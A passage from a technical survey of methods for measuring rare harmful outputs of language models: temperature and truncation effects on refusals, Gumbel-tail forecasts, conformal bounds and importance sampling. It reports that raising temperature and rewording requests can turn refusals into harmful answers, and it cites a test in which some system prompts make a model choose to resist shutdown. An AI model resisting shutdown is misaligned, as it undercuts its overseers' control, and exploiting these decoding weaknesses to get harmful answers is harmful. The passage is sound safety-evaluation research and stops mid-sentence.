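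The direction of the change can also depend on where the answers diverge. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has one way to refuse, with a probability of 0.4, and six harmful answers, with a probability of 0.1 each. If all six harmful answers start with the same token, that token has a probability of 0.6, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a harmful answer to 69%. If they start with six different tokens, each of those tokens has a probability of only 0.1, and the same change lowers the chance to 27%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that low temperatures favour tokens that lead to many individually unlikely continuations, because the software raises the combined probability of those continuations to a power.

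### Truncation can make a violation impossible

Most software also removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Joshi and colleagues describe the two standard methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. This p is a sampling setting and is unrelated to the violation probability.

In the single-choice model, suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and the software uses top-p sampling at 0.95. The refusal alone exceeds 0.95, so the software removes the harmful token, and repeated sampling will never produce the violation. At T = 2, the refusal's probability falls to 0.909. If the software applies temperature before truncation, the harmful token stays in the set and its probability rises from zero to 9.1%.

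Two tests at the same temperature may sample from quite different distributions if their truncation settings differ. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for several open models, including a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.95 and 64 for the Gemma 4 models. An evaluator who disables truncation may find violations that users of the default settings could never see, along with more incoherent text.

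### More inconsistent answers, but less compliance

For *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks to four open models. He ran each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with truncation disabled. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the flip rate, the share of prompts whose five responses at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

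| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, but average compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Both can happen because a flip can be toward either compliance or refusal. If every response is labeled as one or the other, and p is the probability of compliance, the chance that five responses don't all agree is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. If a model complies with a request 99% of the time at a low temperature and 90% of the time at a higher one, this chance rises from 5% to 41%, even though the model is safer on that request at the higher temperature.

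Larsen suggests another reason for the low compliance at T = 1. Sampling at a high temperature may produce less coherent answers that don't engage with the request, and the judge wouldn't count those as compliance. The flips occurred mostly on requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, which pooled all temperatures, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

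Temperature also affects how well one response represents a model's usual behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but 90.3% at T = 1. The 7.6% misclassification rate for single responses is an average across temperatures, so it is too high for greedy tests and too low for tests at T = 1.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. For each model, they selected the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten responses to each, and separated incoherent answers from coherent non-refusals. The share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal rose with temperature for every model. Between T = 1 and T = 2, it rose from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.9% to 38.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. Not all of these non-refusals are violations, because models sometimes refuse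 harmless prompts. The selection also leaves out prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding, and a higher temperature could make refusals more common on those prompts.

A widely cited 2023 study reported that changing decoding settings could overcome the safety training of open models. But Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment and attributed the effect to the combination of using random settings and selecting the best of many responses.

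### Incoherent outputs can reverse the trend

Broadwater measured failure rates at several temperatures in two experiments. In the first, which used only Gemma 3n E4B, the rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. The second used 90 other prompts and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Rates for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B stayed roughly flat, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%.

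The two results for Gemma may be compatible. In the first experiment, its rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 0.7, and a test of 90 prompts could easily miss a change of that size.

The fall for GPT-OSS depends on counting gibberish as failure. At T = 0, 6.1% of its outputs were gibberish, and only 1.7% were harmful outputs or unclear refusals. The failure rate fell to 3% at T = 0.8, so gibberish must have fallen by at least about three percentage points, even if all the other failures disappeared. Greedy decoding often produces repetitive, degenerate text, so a little randomness may have made the model more coherent. We can't tell from the overall rate whether harmful outputs became more or less common.

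A judge looking for useful harmful content would have counted the gibberish as safe. Changes in coherence can therefore make the same model look safer or more dangerous as temperature rises, depending on the judge. At extreme settings, these changes can dominate the results. Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs as degenerate at T = 2 with the model's default truncation, so they switched to another truncation method for that model. A temperature sweep should report incoherent outputs as a separate category.

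### Why results vary at a temperature of zero

Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts flipped at T = 0, even though greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything after that word may then change.

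*The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order of addition changes between runs. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the calculations. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproducibility as an achievable engineering goal, though it makes the server slower.

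The judge's labels can also vary. Larsen found that all five greedy responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge labeled these identical responses inconsistently for one of 643 Llama prompts and nine of 154 Qwen prompts. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

The true number is probably higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 Qwen prompts, it alone would produce about 51 flips. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it more inconsistent. An evaluator can remove the noise on identical texts by judging each distinct text once and reusing the label, although this won't correct a wrong label.

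Repeated samples at T = 0 are a poor substitute for samples at a normal temperature. They measure how often small numerical differences on one server change the model's choice between nearly tied tokens, and that frequency may change with different hardware or traffic. Some prompts also fail every time at T = 0, so a failure rate above zero doesn't by itself show that the model's behaviour varies.

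### Choosing a temperature for the test

To predict the number of incidents, an evaluator should measure the mean violation rate at the temperature and truncation settings the product uses. The same settings are appropriate for estimating the deployment any-violation probability and the tail. If 80% of queries run at T = 0.7 and 20% at T = 1, and both groups have the same query distribution, the overall mean rate is 0.8 × μ(0.7) + 0.2 × μ(1). Greedy decoding is useful for quickly comparing two versions of a model, but a greedy test that finds no violations provides little evidence about rare violations at higher temperatures.

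A mean rate measured at one temperature can't be converted to another by formula, because the conversion depends on how the risk is spread over tokens and queries. An evaluator who has the outputs and the model's token probabilities can instead reweight each output by its likelihood at the new temperature, divided by its likelihood at the test temperature. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the likelihood of a complete output, y, at temperature T:

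P_T(y) = P₁(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here P₁(y) is the output's likelihood at T = 1, and Zₜ is the sum of every vocabulary token's probability at step t, each raised to the power 1/T. This version assumes no truncation.

Reweighting works only if the test could have produced every violation that is possible at the new settings. A greedy test doesn't meet this condition, and a truncated one may not. The two temperatures also need to be close, especially for long outputs. If the likelihood ratio averages 1.02 per token, the ratio for a 500-token output is about 20,000, so a few outputs could determine the estimate.

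When users can choose the temperature, the any-violation rate should reflect the riskiest setting they can choose. The evaluator should test several temperatures across the permitted range and find the riskiest one for each query. A query with a p(x) of 0.6 may be riskiest at a low temperature, and one with a p(x) of 0.0001 at a high temperature. Picking the highest measured rate would exaggerate the risk, because some rates are high by chance. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using one set of samples to choose the temperature and another to estimate the rate.

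A provider can also narrow the permitted temperature range or make refusals less sensitive to temperature. Howard and colleagues' method first generates the beginning of a greedy answer. If it looks like a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards the text and samples normally. Among prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples at T = 2 fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. The method doesn't protect against harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

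## Can the tail of the risk be estimated from a small test set?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test queries and has estimated p(x), the chance that one output to query x is a violation, for each of them. The highest estimate is 0.0001. The product will soon receive 100,000 similar queries, and the developer wants to know how high p(x) will be for the riskiest of them. But a kind of query that makes up one in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in the test set. The developer could extrapolate from the highest estimates to rarer queries, which requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Alternatively, the developer could calculate a bound that holds for any shape, but such bounds can't cover queries much rarer than those a test set of this size is likely to include.

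### Extreme value theory

Engineers face the same problem with floods and storms, because anyone designing a dam has to plan for events larger than any on record. *Lecture 11 Extreme Value Analysis*, a set of university slides, uses the example of Hurricane Harvey, which dropped 60.58 inches of rain near Nederland, Texas, where a year's rainfall averages about 59 inches.

Coles, in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, a standard textbook, starts from a result about maxima that resembles the central limit theorem for averages. Take the highest of n independent values from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must have the form

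P(maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − c)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here c sets the location, σ sets the spread, and ξ determines which of three families the distribution belongs to. If ξ is positive, it is a Fréchet distribution, and very high values are fairly common because the tail falls only as a power law. If ξ is negative, it is a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. If ξ is zero, it is a Gumbel distribution. Normal and exponential data both lead to this case.

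Using only the maximum wastes data, so analysts often use every value above a high threshold, u. Gilleland (2014), in lecture slides on extremes, gives the approximate distribution of the amount y by which such values exceed u:

P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. Its ξ is the same as for the maxima, although its σ generally differs. If a fraction ζ of all values exceed u, the level that one value in n exceeds is

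xₙ = u + (σ/ξ) × [(nζ)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ log(nζ) when ξ is zero. Hydrologists call xₙ a return level, and the "100-year flood" is the best-known example. For p(x), it is the tail quantile at a fraction of 1/n.

The forecast depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of values exceed u. The level that one in 100,000 values exceeds is then 3.7σ above u if ξ is −0.2, 6.9σ if ξ is zero, and 14.9σ if ξ is 0.2. A few dozen extreme values are usually too few to distinguish these cases.

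### A straight line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating ξ by assuming that it is zero for a transformed version of p(x), which they call the elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from −2.6 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half. The inner logarithm spreads out small probabilities, and the outer one ensures that any forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

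Their Gumbel-tail method starts by calculating ψ for every query in a test set of m queries and keeping the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. The method estimates this share as i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score, so the top score among 999 queries counts as a one-in-1,000 event. It then fits a line by ordinary least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. To find ψₙ, the score that one query in n exceeds, set S(ψₙ) to 1/n. This gives −log n = aψₙ + b, and therefore

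ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a detailed analysis of the method, has the plus sign.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries reach a p(x) of 0.000001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.0001. Their scores are −2.626 and −2.220. A line through these two points has a slope of −5.68 and an intercept of −19.5. For n = 100,000, the corrected formula gives a score of −1.41, or a p(x) of about 0.017. The printed formula would give 0.996. The forecasts in the paper have much smaller errors than that, so the wrong sign is almost certainly a misprint.

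The calculation is easier to follow after converting back to probabilities. If qₙ is the p(x) that one query in n exceeds, then

−log qₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

In the example, each tenfold increase in n divides −log qₙ by 1.5, so the exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 for the top 0.01% and −1.78 for the top 0.001%. Extending a straight line through log p itself would instead give exponents of −2 and 0 for those last two groups. That would mean certain failure for the top 0.001% and an impossible probability of 100 at the next step.

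Small errors in the test values have large effects on forecasts this far into the tail. Halving the estimate for the top 0.1% would lower the forecast for the top 0.001% from 0.017 to 0.006, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 0.039.

Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast three kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n queries, and its forecast is qₙ. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the share of queries with p(x) above a threshold, they find the n at which qₙ equals that threshold. In the example, p(x) exceeds 0.1 on about one query in 2.6 million and 0.5 on about one in 2.4 billion. To forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one violation across n particular queries, they simulate a deployment. They draw n values of p(x), using the fitted line for anything rarer than one in m and the test results for the rest, and then combine the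 values.

They justify the Gumbel assumption mainly by analogy. A language model's error falls roughly as a power of training compute, and they compare searching more queries for the worst one to training with more compute. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight. A firmer argument applies when p(x) is close to 1. If p(x) follows a beta distribution, as in Feng and colleagues' model of repeated attempts, the line becomes straight there, with a slope of −β. But the forecasts mostly concern queries with p(x) far below 1, where this argument doesn't apply.

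### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They split the queries into test and deployment sets, then used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest risk from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

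They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, and so assumes that −log p is log-normal. In the simpler method, ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for the riskiest ones. The table gives the mean absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of each forecast, with the equivalent multiplicative error in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
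|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 (factor of 47) | 2.37 (factor of 235) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 (factor of 6) | 3.66 (factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.29 (factor of 19) | 2.52 (factor of 330) |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better on all three measures, but its average error, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

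Larger test sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal one. The Gumbel-tail method's average log error for worst-query risk fell from 2.02 with 100 test queries to 1.34 with 1,000, while the log-normal method's fell by only 0.08. The ten highest of 1,000 scores come from the top 1% of queries, while the ten highest of 100 come from the top 10%, where the tail may not yet be straight.

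Underestimates matter most for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A forecaster who knew the tail perfectly and reported qₙ would underestimate the maximum about 63% of the time, because the highest p(x) among n queries exceeds qₙ with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. For a forecast of qₙ, 63% is therefore the right comparison, not the 50% that Jones and colleagues treat as the figure for an unbiased method. The 34% rate suggests that the Gumbel-tail method usually sets qₙ too high, which is the safer error.

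The method did better on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. The method's average log error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 respectively when no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

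They also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheaper or a more capable model should generate test queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### What the forecasts leave out

For most of the misuse results, Jones and colleagues replaced p(x), as an ordinary safety test would measure it, with two proxies that they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. Sampling thousands of answers to each query would have taken too much compute. One proxy is the probability of a single fixed sentence that contains part of a harmful answer. The other is the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. A model can express the same information in many ways, so the probability of one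 sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. A straight tail for the sentence also doesn't guarantee a straight tail for all harmful answers.

A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. With 100 or 500 answers per query and up to 10,000 deployment queries, the method's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test set as the forecast. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted that the worst query's p(x) would exceed 0.5.

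This is encouraging, but estimates of p(x) from 100 answers are noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the risk. If 10,000 queries all had a p(x) of 0.01, the highest estimate would typically be 0.06 or 0.07. The measured deployment values contain the same kind of noise as the test values, so comparing the two can't reveal this exaggeration.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten scores makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that the method gives no measure of uncertainty. They also draw test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real users change over time and attackers adapt to the model's answers. Their misuse tests extrapolated the worst-query risk from 100 queries to at most 90,000, a factor of 900. They expect the method to extend to deployments too large to simulate, but the experiments can't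 confirm this.

### When the tail isn't straight

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the method's errors mathematically and found that it would be biased even if the tail were perfectly straight. The usual estimate, i/(m + 1), makes the top test scores seem slightly less rare than they are on average, which pushes the extended line too high. When the deployment set is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment set contains. When it is 1,000 times the size, the multiple is nearly ten. This may explain why Jones and colleagues found larger overestimates in longer forecasts.

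An evaluator can remove this average bias by slightly adjusting the estimated rarity of each score, but the forecasts still vary from one test set to another. Using more than ten scores reduces this variation when the tail is straight, but can make the forecast worse when the tail is curved because the line then has to fit a wider range of scores. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest comparing forecasts from different numbers of scores to see which problem is more serious.

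If the tail is curved, the forecast is too high when scores rise more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, and too low when they rise faster. Schwarzer and Niekum scored prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, by the probability that a small model's reply would begin with a harmful word. They kept the deployment set ten times the size of the test set. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. The method can therefore overestimate risk at one scale and underestimate it at another.

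The most dangerous errors come from rare kinds of query that are missing from the test set. Consider model B from the earlier sections, which always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no failing query. Every measured p(x) is then zero, so the evaluator has no tail to extrapolate. If the ordinary queries had small positive risks, the evaluator could fit a line and get a reasonable-looking forecast, but it would describe only those queries. A generalized Pareto distribution can handle curvature better than a straight line, but it still can't account for kinds of query missing from the test set.

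Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates in practice when they tested 11 open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend as models got larger.

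These figures probably make the method look worse than a careful evaluation would. The test sets were less than half the size of Jones and colleagues' smallest, and reporting the worst deployment size for each model selects the largest errors. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm. Still, the underestimates in all 11 models are a concern, since the prompts came from real users and both sets came from the same distribution.

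A test set can give a poor estimate of the tail of the risk even if test and deployment queries come from only slightly different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have tails that differ by any chosen amount. In their example, a deployment has N queries, and a new, very risky kind of query is added to the deployment distribution with probability 2/N. When N is large, the addition barely changes the distribution, but the riskiest deployment queries will usually be of the new kind.

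They propose changing the model. They repeatedly divide training queries into small test sets and large deployment sets, then train the model so that forecasts from the test sets match the results on the deployment sets. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the highest risk, because the training discourages changes that would make the model riskier. A gentler form of training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts.

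Training a model to do well on a risk measure can make the measure less informative. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this in their first attempt on WildChat, where the forecasts improved greatly but the models' replies had collapsed into asterisks. They therefore don't count those runs as evidence for the method and recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

### New wordings of known requests

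Angell and colleagues address the problem with proxies by estimating the probability of a harmful answer itself, using importance sampling, which needs far fewer samples. Ordinary rewordings of a request often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. Grok-3, a model from xAI, wrote 25 rewordings for each of 309 requests and refused to reword the other four in the benchmark.

One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table compares the original wording with the riskiest of the 25 alternatives for each model.

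| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

When the researchers directly sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared within a few samples, so these estimates aren't just errors of the method. A test set with one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if the evaluator knows p(x) exactly for each wording.

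Angell and colleagues then tested whether some wordings could predict the risk of others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with a p(x) of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Taking F from the evaluation set gave predictions close to what they observed in the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

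Angell and colleagues describe this as an application of extreme value theory, but the formula uses the measured distribution and doesn't extrapolate its tail. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance that at least one new query exceeds τ is zero, however many new queries there are. The prediction is also unreliable when very few evaluation queries exceed τ. If one of about 2,300 does, the predicted chance for 5,400 new queries is 90%, but one case is compatible with true rates that give chances from about 11% to almost 100%.

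The random split also makes the test easier than predicting risk on new requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the evaluation set almost certainly contained some version of all 309 requests. The results therefore support predictions about new wordings of familiar requests. Testing predictions about unfamiliar requests would require keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set.

### Bounds that assume no shape

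An evaluator can calculate an upper bound on a tail quantile without making assumptions about the tail. To find a value that p(x) exceeds for at most a fraction α of queries, the simplest choice is the highest p(x) among N test queries, which is too low only if all N fall below the true quantile. By the rule of three, this choice gives 95% confidence if N is at least about 3/α. With 1,000 test queries, the highest p(x) is a 95% upper bound on the quantile for the worst 0.3% of queries, but not on more extreme quantiles. The bound assumes that the evaluator knows p(x) for each test query, which isn't an issue when the values are harm scores for single outputs.

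*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) takes a more general approach by calculating a confidence band for the whole distribution of losses, where a loss is any score that is higher for worse outcomes. The band gives bounds on many quantiles and on expected shortfall, the average loss within a given worst fraction of cases. These bounds all hold simultaneously at the chosen confidence level, so an evaluator can look at several of them without weakening the guarantee.

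The number of test queries needed depends on the confidence band. A classic band from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality has the same width everywhere, which makes it very loose in the tail, so it needs about 1.5/α² queries for 95% confidence instead of 3/α. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the approach in *Quantile Risk Control* often overestimates risk, and that later methods based on weighted averages of the sorted losses give tighter bounds.

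*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies such bounds to choosing the prompt that tells a model how to perform a task. A developer calculates an upper bound on the chosen risk measure for each candidate prompt and avoids prompts that do well on average but sometimes produce very bad answers. The paper tests this on open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation, and extends the bounds to some changes in the query distribution.

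Conformal methods instead guarantee that the risk on the next case stays at or below a target. They do this by using a calibration set to choose a setting, such as the strictness of a filter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) controls the expected loss, and shows that controlling a quantile is the same problem with a loss of 1 when a case exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The standard method adds one imaginary worst case to the calibration set. With N clean cases, the calculated rate is 1/(N + 1), so 999 clean cases are enough for a target of one in 1,000.

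This takes about a third as many cases as the 95% bound because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky calibration set can lead the developer to unknowingly choose a setting with a risk well above the target. The table compares the number of test cases each approach needs if no case exceeds the limit.

| Worst fraction of cases | Average guarantee, conformal | 95% confidence, highest value | 95% confidence, equal-width band |
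|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 billion |

Recent work extends conformal methods to expected shortfall. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev makes this possible:

ES_α = minimum over t of {t + E[max(S − t, 0)]/α}

For any fixed t, the part in brackets is an ordinary average plus a constant, so methods for controlling averages can control it. The bracketed part is never below the expected shortfall, so keeping it under a target also keeps the expected shortfall under that target. For model D from the earlier sections, which scores 1 on 1% of outputs and 0 on the rest, setting t to zero gives 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the worst 5%, the same value as before.

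*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls expected shortfall directly in this average sense and trains the model to perform better under the constraint. Its guarantee requires that losses never increase as the setting becomes stricter, and that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Exchangeability fails if responses gradually become more toxic. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* addresses that case.

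None of these methods can rule out serious harm in the part of the tail beyond the observed data. Suppose 300 outputs all have a harm score of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. With 95% confidence, up to 1% of outputs could score above zero, and without further assumptions they could all score 1. The upper bound on expected shortfall is then 0.2 for the worst 5% of outputs and 1, the highest possible value, for the worst 1%. With 3,000 outputs that all scored zero, the bound for the worst 1% would be 0.1. If the harm score had no upper limit, no finite bound would be possible.

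Changes in the query distribution weaken the bounds further. *Conformal Risk Control* shows how its guarantee degrades as calibration and deployment cases become less alike. When the tolerated violation rate is very low, even a small change can be enough to reach it. If the model always fails on a new kind of query that makes up 0.1% of deployment queries, that kind alone produces an average of one violation per 1,000 queries, however large the calibration set was.

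ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, about one message a day would have a p(x) above some threshold, and bounding that threshold with 95% confidence would take 7.5 billion test queries, or three days of traffic. A developer with only a million test queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of 2,500. They could partly check the method by fitting the line to 1,000 of those queries and comparing its forecast with the rest. A poor forecast would be good reason to distrust the longer extrapolation, but a good forecast would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the million queries would probably include none of a kind that appears once in 100 million messages, or 25 times a day in ChatGPT's traffic.

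## How does importance sampling measure harms too rare to observe?

The forecasts in the previous section start from values of p(x), and plain sampling measures small values poorly. If p(x) is 0.0001, 500 sampled outputs contain no violation 95% of the time, so the estimate is zero. Otherwise they usually contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 0.002, 20 times too high. Importance sampling draws the outputs from a different model that often produces violations, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

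### Sampling one model to measure another

Call the model under test the target. The second model, called the proposal, is a version of the target made likelier to fail. For a fixed query, let P(y) be the probability that the target produces output y, and let q(y) be the probability that the proposal does. V(y) is 1 if y is a violation and 0 if it isn't. The violation probability, written p from here on, is a sum over all possible outputs:

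p = Σ P(y) V(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) doesn't change the sum:

p = Σ q(y) × [P(y)/q(y)] × V(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the proposal, so an evaluator can estimate it by sampling n outputs from the proposal and calculating

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) V(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/q(y)

The weight w(y) corrects for how much more often the proposal produces an output than the target does. Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the target and 0.5 under the proposal, so its weight is 0.0002. About half the samples will be that answer, so averaging the weights, with harmless samples counted as zero, gives about 0.0001. To find P(y), the evaluator runs the target on the text the proposal generated and multiplies the probabilities the target assigns to each token.

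The estimate is unbiased because the expected value of each term is the sum above, which equals p. This requires only that the proposal can produce every violation that the target can, because safe outputs contribute zero whatever their weights.

### What makes a proposal good

The best possible proposal produces only violations, in the same proportions as the target does:

q*(y) = P(y) V(y)/p

Every weight is then exactly p, so a single sample gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing p, but it shows what a real proposal should resemble. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance of the estimate into two parts that measure how far a proposal is from this ideal:

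Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the proposal's violation rate. The first part is large when the proposal rarely produces violations. The second part depends on χ², which is zero if the proposal produces the various violations in the same proportions as the target, and grows as the proportions diverge.

If p = 0.0001 and we draw 500 samples, plain sampling has r = 0.0001 and χ² = 0, so its relative error is √(9,999/500), or about 450%. A proposal that fails half the time, and produces each kind of failure in the same proportions as the target, has a relative error of √(1/500), or about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about five million outputs to reach the same error.

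Making the proposal fail more than half the time helps only a little. At an r of 0.9, the error would fall to 1.5%. The proportions of different kinds of harmful answer matter much more. Suppose there are two kinds, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the target, and the proposal produces the first 49% of the time and the second 1% of the time. It still fails half the time, but its relative error is 22%.

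### Half the truth with a small error bar

Now suppose the proposal produces the first kind of harmful answer half the time and the second kind only once in a million outputs. In 500 samples, the second kind has a 0.05% chance of appearing. The evaluator will almost always see about 250 answers of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.0001, and estimate p as 0.00005.

That is half the true value, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. The weights are all equal, so the estimated relative error is about 4.5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.000046 to 0.000054. The estimator is still unbiased because about one batch in 2,000 contains an answer of the second kind, whose weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, or 1,000 times the true value. The true relative error is about 2,200%, five times that of plain sampling.

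Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. A common check for uneven weights, the effective sample size, doesn't detect it:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

The formula, applied to the violations in a sample, gives the number of equally weighted violations that would be as informative. With the 49%-and-1% proposal, about 250 violations have an effective sample size of about 20, which correctly indicates a large error. With the one-in-a-million proposal, the 250 observed violations have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 250. Yang and colleagues note more generally that if a kind of failure never appears in the sample, the effective sample size can stay high however badly the proposal covers that failure.

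### How many samples are enough?

Because the observed weights can mislead, statisticians have looked for conditions based on the distributions themselves. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the necessary sample size to 1 + χ², where χ² compares the whole target distribution with the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance often demands far more samples than good performance requires, and they use a different measure of distance. For a rare violation, it depends on the ratio

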